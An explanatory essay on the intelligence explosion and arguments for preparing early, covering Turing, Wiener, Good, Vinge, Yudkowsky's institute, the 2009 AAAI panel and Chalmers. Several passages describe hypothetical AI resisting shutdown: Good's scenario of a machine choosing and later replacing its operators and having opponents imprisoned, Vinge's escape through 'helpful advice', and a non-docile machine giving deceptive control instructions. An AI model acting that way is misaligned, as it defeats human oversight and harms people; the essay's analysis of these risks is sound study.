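# Preparing for an intelligence explosion before it happens

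## What an intelligence explosion is and what preparing early means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its pace, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Whether anyone should prepare for an intelligence explosion before knowing if or when it will happen is a separate question.

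An intelligence explosion would come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In his sense, it can therefore happen without an explosion. It also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. An AI system that writes a faster payroll program does not meet this condition, because the program does not help to make further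 improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Others use the term more loosely for any large speed-up. The looser sense matters more for preparation, since a tenfold speed-up would strain governments whether or not it led to infinite capabilities.

A small example shows why the loop might or might not run away. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes it from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that AI systems as able as human engineers take over the job. After two years their hardware runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at which point speed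 in the model is infinite. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible, but speed could increase a great deal before reaching physical limits.

If each doubling instead needs twice as much work as the last, because engineers have used up the easy ideas, the second doubling needs four years of work at the original speed. The machines now run twice as fast, so it takes two years. Every later doubling also takes two years, and progress holds steady. If each doubling needs three times the work of the last, the second takes three years, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Much of the technical dispute is about which of these cases AI research resembles.

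The example concerns chips, but Chan and colleagues worry more about software, because a company can start using a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. In the loop they describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

An intelligence explosion would be expected to produce superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which is a non-biological system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AlphaGo does not qualify because, although it beats everyone at the board game Go, it does nothing else. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a very high bar for superintelligence. The system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated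 experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superhuman AI could arrive without an explosion, because recursive improvement is only one of the four routes the report describes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are scale, new technical approaches, and large collectives of AI systems.

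### What a non-biological mind could do

Some reasons to expect machines to pass the human level rather than settle near it have little to do with cleverness. A digital mind is a set of files, so its owner can copy it, with everything it has learned, onto as many computers as are available. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* contrasts this with brains, which reproduce slowly and start out helpless, without their parents' knowledge.

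Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how many copies of an AI researcher one company could run. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a human up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the second figure is off by a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ now. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do. The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of progress. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a genius, however many there are.

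Another difference is that more computing power can make a digital mind think faster. Its operators can also pause it and resume it later with nothing lost, or edit it. AI Impacts gives the example of a human brain emulated in software. An experimenter could add neurons to one region of the cortex, or make them more excitable, and see what happened, which would be far harder in a living brain.

Hinton (2023) observes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical digital agents can each learn from a different dataset and share the results by averaging. People have to teach one another, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of what somebody else did is not always enough to learn how to act.

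Genewein and colleagues also list drawbacks of machine intelligence. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Neil Lawrence has argued that humans form deep abstractions because they can communicate only through a narrow channel, and that machines without this bottleneck may never learn to do so. A superintelligence would still face physical limits and problems too complex for any computer. But the advantages of copying, speed and sharing all grow with computing power, which does not improve human brains, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap between machines and humans to widen.

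### Will happen, could happen, should prepare

People often conflate the claims that an intelligence explosion will happen, that it could happen, and that somebody should prepare for it. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at everything. The models of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show how it might not, if new ideas become harder to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that even measured gains over a few generations of AI systems would not settle the matter, because they need not add up to sustained acceleration. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contains the stronger objection that no system in sixty years has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. That was written before AI systems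 took over most of the coding inside the companies that build them. Taken at face value, the objection is a reason to be less confident that an explosion is coming, but it is much weaker evidence that one is impossible, since the past would look the same if the process had simply not begun.

The claim that an intelligence explosion could happen has wider support. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come and how to govern it. The academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than the company staff. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably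 leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because most of the 182 people invited did not take part, and the interviewers found many of those who did through publications and workshops on the subject or through recommendations.

Chalmers holds that even a small chance of an explosion is reason to think about what forms it might take and how to influence the outcome. That conclusion does not follow just from an explosion being possible. A person could think an explosion unlikely and still want to prepare in case it happens, or be sure that one is coming and think it far too early to do anything useful.

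### The argument for early preparation

Spelled out, the step from "could" to "should prepare" needs five premises.

1. Superhuman AI cannot be ruled out.
2. Its effects could be vast and irreversible.
3. Safeguards have a lead time (the time it takes to work them out and put them in place), and nobody knows how long it is.
4. The warning may be shorter than the lead time.
5. Something useful can be done now.

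If all five premises hold, some preparation should start before the science is complete. None of them refers to an intelligence explosion, but one is relevant mainly to premise 4, because very fast progress would leave little time between the first clear signs and the event. Slower change might also leave too little time. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* describes a world in which AI systems gain control of the economy at a pace that is gradual for them but fast for humans.

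People who think superhuman AI is impossible, or that the idea is meaningless, reject Premise 1. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) collects examples, including the magazine editor Kevin Kelly's view that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and it has not protected them. The premise is also modest, so refuting it would take something close to a proof that superhuman AI is impossible.

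People who expect to be able to switch off a dangerous machine deny premise 2, as does the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies to both that a machine pursuing almost any goal will fail if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to prevent that. Chan and colleagues themselves raise a milder doubt, that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

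Russell supports premise 3 with the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. Chan and colleagues think that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years. One comment on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* suggests a century or more, because the safest designs may depend on solving hard philosophical problems. Another commenter disputes the premise, arguing that solving problems depends mostly on total resources rather than the passing of time, so a large effort made late could do as well. A third replies that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. The psychologist Steven Pinker is confident that the safety culture of advanced societies will deal with the risks, which implies that safeguards will be ready without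 a head start.

People who say superhuman AI is too far off to worry about are disputing premise 4, because they assume there will be time later. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting over "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The economist Robin Hanson makes the assumption more specific in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of Russell's book of that name. He says people will learn slowly as the technology develops, and will know a lot more a decade beforehand. But Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research-capable systems internally, so much of the automation could take place with no outsider seeing it. Ten years of warning would be enough for a safeguard that takes two years but not for one that takes thirty, so the premise depends on both the amount of warning and the time safeguards take, which are unknown.

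Hanson's more serious objection is to premise 5. He writes that being told about superhuman AI now is like being told about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when nobody could have done much with the warning. He thinks it would be better to accumulate general resources and wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that money spent today has an opportunity cost, so those who want to spend it must justify doing so. In 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed making companies report how much of their research AI systems carry out, funding ways to verify international agreements, writing emergency plans, and paying for better medical countermeasures. Several of these proposals depend on companies and systems that did not exist in their present form when Hanson was writing, so they do not show that he was wrong at the time.

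The premises also don't settle how much to prepare. In the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson accepts that a few people should work on the problem now to keep track of it. He balks at Russell's much larger request that the whole field stop building machines that optimise a fixed objective.

### Two readings of "independent of the timeline"

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and it is best expressed as probabilities spread over many years. The claim that the case for preparing does not depend on the timeline has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the right projects and the right balance between them are the same whether superhuman AI is three years away or fifty. On the weak reading, some preparation is justified on any credible timeline, but the kind and amount may depend on the date.

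*Broad Timelines*, Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, forecasts AI that transforms the world with a median date of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before events are already under way, when only blunt responses will be left, so planners have to take the whole range into account. This favours the weak reading. He also observes that founding a research field or completing a PhD is worthwhile only if enough years remain, which is evidence against the strong reading. A defender of the strong reading would need to fill the whole programme with work whose value hardly depends on when such AI arrives.

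The weak reading can be challenged for both very short and very long timelines. If superhuman AI were a few weeks away, few new safeguards could be ready in time, and if it were centuries away, Hanson's comparison with 1500 would apply. It is also unclear how much the weak reading requires, because the handful of people Hanson would assign to keep watch might already satisfy it.

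## The first warnings: Turing, Wiener and Good, 1951 to 1970

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good put forward most of the arguments for early preparation between 1951 and 1970. One of the most impressive learning machines of that period played checkers. The three men had different dangers in mind. Turing expected machines to overtake people, Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for anyone to correct them, and Good thought they would design their own successors.

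### Turing on the off switch

Turing, a British mathematician, broke German naval codes in the Second World War and then designed computers. On 15 May 1951 he gave a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?", which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss whether turning off the power would work. He said that pigs or rats might also overtake humans one day, but that people don't worry about this because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand.

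Turing (1951) went further in a second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC discussion programme. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He expected intellectuals to have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In this passage Turing did not describe an intelligence explosion, since none of his machines designs a better one, and he did not propose a safeguard.

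Turing may not have meant his forecast as a warning. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire on intellectuals who cared more about keeping their power than about independent thought, though he believes Turing was sincere about what machines could become. If so, the forecast was serious, but Turing was not asking anyone to prepare. Few people would have acted on it anyway. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, estimates that a talk on the station that broadcast Turing's usually drew around 90,000 listeners, and could find only one review of his. The reviewer complained that it is a misuse of words to say a machine thinks.

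### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an article, *The Machine Age*, for the *New York Times*, which never published it. Vice quotes the article's warning that each degree of independence given to a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener made his argument more fully in 1960.

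Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, starts from the fact that learning machines do things their designers did not foresee. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs of the time could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but warned that they may not understand it until the machine has finished.

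An off switch does not help somebody who cannot tell when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war from a war game, because nobody could give it enough experience of actual nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points with a policy that destroys the country.

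Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats this as an early version of the alignment problem.

The argument does not depend on superhuman AI. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, and his bottle factory example requires only a fast machine with a badly chosen target. The argument adds to the case for early preparation by showing that some safeguards cannot wait for a warning, because there may be no time to correct a fast machine's purpose once it is running.

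### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that consistently beat him, answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. A machine "is not a genie" and has no will, he wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that somebody has not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

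Samuel's reply is a good answer to the idea that machines will rebel, which Wiener had invited by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters. But the danger in the bottle factory example is that the factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's reply leaves open the possibility that a programmer might give a machine the wrong instructions.

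By allowing for subsidiary intentions, he also concedes more than he seems to have noticed. Russell points out that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Preventing this would be a subsidiary intention, and the machine could have it without an independent will.

Turing had already dealt with a similar slogan, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. In the 1951 broadcast, Jones reports, he agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but saw no reason to assume that people know what their orders will lead to.

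Samuel had a further argument, which bears more on Good than on Wiener. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, reports his view that programs would one day instruct machines to design and build more powerful machines, but only after somebody had shown them how. That would require still greater human understanding, so Samuel expected humans to stay on top. His own program is an awkward case for this view, because he gave it two routines for learning from experience and it became better at checkers than he was. He explained that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, not through any technique that people could not know. That is true, but speed was what worried Wiener. Samuel had needed to understand how a machine could learn checkers, but he had not needed to play as well as it did.

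He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He was discussing networks of simulated neurons, which later became the main way of building AI systems.

Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind when he commented on an older paper of Wiener's. He wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called the fears largely unjustified. This was a fair description of the previous twenty years, but the safe operation of weak machines is poor evidence about strong ones. In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that machines are dangerous because they embody human stupidities and shortcomings. A badly chosen purpose is one of those shortcomings, so the two men may have agreed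 more than either thought.

### Good's explosion

Good had worked under Turing as a codebreaker. A note to Good's 1962 essay traces the idea of an explosion to his 1951 contribution to a statistics journal. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, lukeprog (2012) finds a precursor in 1949 lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a critical level of complexity above which automata could build others more complex than themselves.

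lukeprog also quotes Good's 1959 lecture for IBM, which already has the core of the argument. Once a machine is good enough, people can set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" follows, and people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether this leads to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race depends on how the machines handle it, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

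*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) tried to show how people might build such a machine. Good expected the hard part to be building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Its makers could educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had seen before, but not the infinite speeds of some later models.

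Good saw two obstacles to an intelligence explosion. The first was that a selfish machine might not build a better machine to replace it, in which case he would let it improve itself instead. This would allow the explosion to continue, but it would leave people with a selfish machine that is growing more powerful. The second was that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although Good thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor's note in the essay adds a third doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent machine would make little progress on them for a very long time.

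The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The filmmaker James Barrat reprints the key passages in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on the dangers of AI.

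That an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines nearly follows from the definition. People would design the first one, and it would be better at design than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself, unless machines have hit a ceiling. The argument that this would lead to an explosion is weaker, because the definition does not rule out improvements becoming harder and harder to find. Chalmers later restated the argument with explicit premises.

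Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because having children was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only human intelligence, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

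### Who controls the machine

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Writers often quote this remark, but Barrat points out that they tend to leave off the condition.

So people would have to learn from the machine how to control it. If it is docile, it gives them honest instructions. If it is not, it can refuse, or give them instructions that leave it free, and people far less intelligent than the machine would struggle to tell those from honest ones. The instructions are therefore reliable only if the machine is already safe. Good had arrived at Wiener's problem, because people stay in control only if somebody gets the machine's motives right before it is running.

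A defender of the proviso could say that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people might ask the machine for a method of control and test the method before relying on it. They would still have to contain the machine in the meantime and work out the tests in advance.

By 1970 Good had explained why containment might fail. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he considered the suggestion that people should be ready to switch off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good advised keeping an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as people should with politicians, but did not say how. In 1982 he suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first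 and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical one, an idea with the same weakness as the proviso.

### Why he wanted it early, and what changed his mind

The 1965 paper nonetheless opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good expected such machines to create social problems, but thought they might also solve them, along with the problems that microbes and people had already caused. Barrat infers that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, three years after the Cuban missile crisis, and that he remembered how much computing machines had helped to win the Second World War.

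Good was comparing the danger of building the machine with the danger of going without it. The comparison is reasonable, but he did not estimate either danger. His sentence also omits a drawback of building the machine sooner, which is that people would have less time to work on safeguards.

Good later reversed the sentence in a biography he wrote, in the third person, for the IEEE Computer Society, which gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. He wrote that the sentence dated from the Cold War and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings". The source for these remarks is Barrat's transcription of a copy that Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him.

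His reason concerned people, and he gave no new argument about how machines improve. In 1962 he had hoped that there would eventually be a single machine under United Nations control, and that if America and Russia each built one, the two would decide to merge. By 1998 he no longer expected rivalry to end so well. According to lukeprog, a writer named Cade had made the pessimistic case in 1966, predicting that major nations would have to either hand control to machines or submit to countries that had already done so.

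### The dates that failed

In the 1962 essay, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He explained his estimate of the cost but gave no reasons for the date. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, but none had been built by either date.

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon was also optimistic. Burck reports that Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and still stood by the prediction in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Wiener was more careful, repeating his friends' guess that machines would play master chess in 10 to 25 years but declining to make one himself.

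A missed date is weak evidence that such a machine is impossible. Suppose someone in 1962 thought there was a 10% chance that an ultraintelligent machine was impossible and, if it was possible, an even chance that it would arrive by 1978. If none has arrived by then, the chance that it is impossible rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. If a second deadline with the same odds also passes, the chance rises to about 31%. Repeated misses should therefore make people more doubtful that the machine is possible, and much more doubtful of the same forecaster's next date.

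The failures do not count against the separate claim that such a machine, once built, would design better ones, but nothing in those decades could do much to confirm that claim either.

By 1970 Good's argument no longer relied on a date. He wrote that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, for good or bad, that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". This is close to the weak reading of independence from the timeline. Good asked for very little. He wanted somebody to start an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

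### What people did about it

Nobody appears to have founded the association. lukeprog's admittedly incomplete timeline, which runs to 1993, lists essays, books and novels, but no organisation or research programme on the subject before the 1990s. The short history in *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, goes straight from Good's paper to work published in 2001.

Most worries about machines in the 1960s were not about an intelligence explosion. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes arguments over automation and unemployment, fear of nuclear war, and a general unease that technology had escaped human control. Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, had many readers and repeated the warning that people who leave decisions to a machine must ask it the right questions in advance (quoted in Brain Pickings). The runaway computer became a subject for films, and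 Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In 1964, Burck listed three fears about the computer: that it would destroy jobs, that it would become intelligent enough to humiliate people, and that people would let it make their moral decisions for them. He did not include the fear that a machine might pursue the wrong goal too fast for anyone to stop it. Some people in government were keen to build thinking machines. In a paper written before the moon landings, the analyst Howard Campaigne argued that if a thinking machine is possible, people must build it as "a matter of self-respect". Ptak (2011) reproduces part of the paper, which comes from the archives of the US National Security Agency.

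It is hard to say how much difference the neglect made. Hanson's comparison with a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500 is partly fair, because nobody in 1970 had a machine on which to test a safeguard. But even without one, Wiener had stated the problem of choosing a machine's purpose, and Good had shown why an off switch might not be enough. An association like the one Good proposed could have developed both ideas at little expense.

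## From warning to formal argument, 1993 to 2013

The first organization like the association Good had asked for appeared in 2000, and its founders at first tried to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. By then Good's idea had reached a wider audience, largely through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction.

### Vinge's wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

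Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and admitted that experts disagreed about how much was needed. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the machines of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. If he was wrong, Vinge expected that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of complex chips, and that no machine would ever "wake up".

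Vinge called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of humans. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could do so much more quickly than people can would leave them roughly where animals are now. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed first, because their job was to extrapolate from technology and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

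The essay does not explain why a greater mind should be unpredictable, but chess suggests a reason. Anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger player could make those moves and would be just as strong, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. The weaker player can still predict losing, because the stronger one is obviously trying to win.

If people knew nothing about the consequences of superhuman AI, any preparation would be as likely to hurt as to help. Vinge came close to this view. He wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, but that it may not be clear which ones would lead to a better outcome. He had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence with computers and networks would be safer than building a separate machine. He ended up unsure, because he thought evolution had made humans treat competition as deadly, and a machine built from scratch might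 be more benign.

Vinge assumed much less ignorance in his other claims. He argued that laws against superhuman AI would fail, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else builds it first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually find some "helpful advice" that led to its freedom. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would build the unrestricted version.

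Most of these predictions concern what people will do before a singularity, when human models still work. If they are right, planners know which safeguards not to rely on. The chess example also suggests where effort might be useful, since someone who knows a superior player's goal can predict the result without predicting the moves. The wall is therefore a good reason not to make detailed plans for life after a singularity, but a much weaker objection to working on what goals the first machines will have, who will build them and how fast.

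### Seed AI and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute's purpose was to hasten the singularity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's declaration that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life", because it promised to solve many of the world's problems.

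Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected programmers to write a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it was superhuman, rather than write a superhuman mind directly. He thought the most likely result was an extremely fast takeoff, after which one machine would have nearly absolute physical power. The programmers would have to give the seed good goals, and those goals would have to survive every rewriting of the system.

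He used the example of a toll bridge to explain how to plan for this. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will improve slowly and that somebody can always shut it down, but a cautious designer of safeguards should assume a takeoff within weeks or hours and no second chance to get them right.

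Yudkowsky also argued that planners should consider the stakes of a scenario as well as its probability. On a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of an AI that decides the fate of billions of people should count as much as the certainty of an AI that controls traffic for a few million. He did not endorse the strict arithmetic, but thought it supported his point.

This gives a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff even if one thinks it unlikely. It does not establish how much to spend, and the arithmetic is easy to abuse because people can invent other unlikely catastrophes that would justify the opposite policy. Yudkowsky conceded that designers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

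In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky still favoured going ahead with AI at full speed. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how he changed his mind in late 2002. He realised that his AI proposals from 1997 would have led to disaster if anyone had been able to carry them out. He had been comparing his project with rival projects, but even the best available project could kill everyone. He concluded that he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

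Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He wrote that anyone who tries to make AI safe without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and will probably finish after someone else has built the first powerful system. Another commenter replied that arriving first is pointless if the plan leads to a bad outcome. That is true of the planner's own machine, but it doesn't address the danger from a rival's. A third commenter suggested that a finished safety method might be combined with the rival's design. Legg's worry about missing things was reasonable, and much of the institute's early technical research proved hard to apply to the neural networks that companies later built.

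The institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By then it no longer aimed to speed up AI development. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its aim of developing formal tools to make general-purpose AI systems "safer and more reliable when they are developed".

### The experts who were not alarmed

Established AI researchers first examined the question as a group in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. AAAI asked them to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked whether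 researchers needed guidelines, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

The panel's members split into three groups covering long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term outcomes wanted to tell the public that these events were unlikely and to explain why scientists were comfortable.

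The interim report does not give that explanation. It comes closest to a reason when it mentions the pace of the field, which AI scientists themselves found "somewhat disappointing". Horvitz and Selman contrast this with 1975, when molecular biologists met at the same place because they had just learned to alter genes and urgently needed to decide what to do.

Slow progress was good evidence in 2009 that an explosion was not about to happen, but it was poor evidence about much stronger machines, as was the safe record of the machines Samuel knew. Later history suggests that the pace of progress strongly influenced the panel's attitude. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that members saw no urgent need for action and thought the warnings from outside the field were alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine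 perception had started to work. Horvitz himself co-wrote a warning about an intelligence explosion in 2026.

The sceptics still recommended research. They agreed that it would be valuable to find ways to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, to reduce surprises. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", a classification of the possible kinds, and technical work on how likely and how dangerous each would be. Other proposals covered privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, and smoother handovers between machines and people.

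On crime, the panel fully accepted the principle of preparing early, without waiting for evidence. Its members knew of no case in which anyone had used AI for malicious software that learns about its victims, but they recommended working on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". A sceptic can consistently support this work without supporting a crash programme on superhuman AI, because malicious software already existed and its next version was easy to imagine.

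In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that long-running project back to the panel. The project resembles the association Good had asked for.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear logical argument for the institute's fears. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, so he was hardly a hostile reader. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a clear argument that superintelligence will come, but it left open whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

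Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples are nuclear war, an energy shortage, unwillingness and deliberate prevention. Lack of ability does not count. If it did, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

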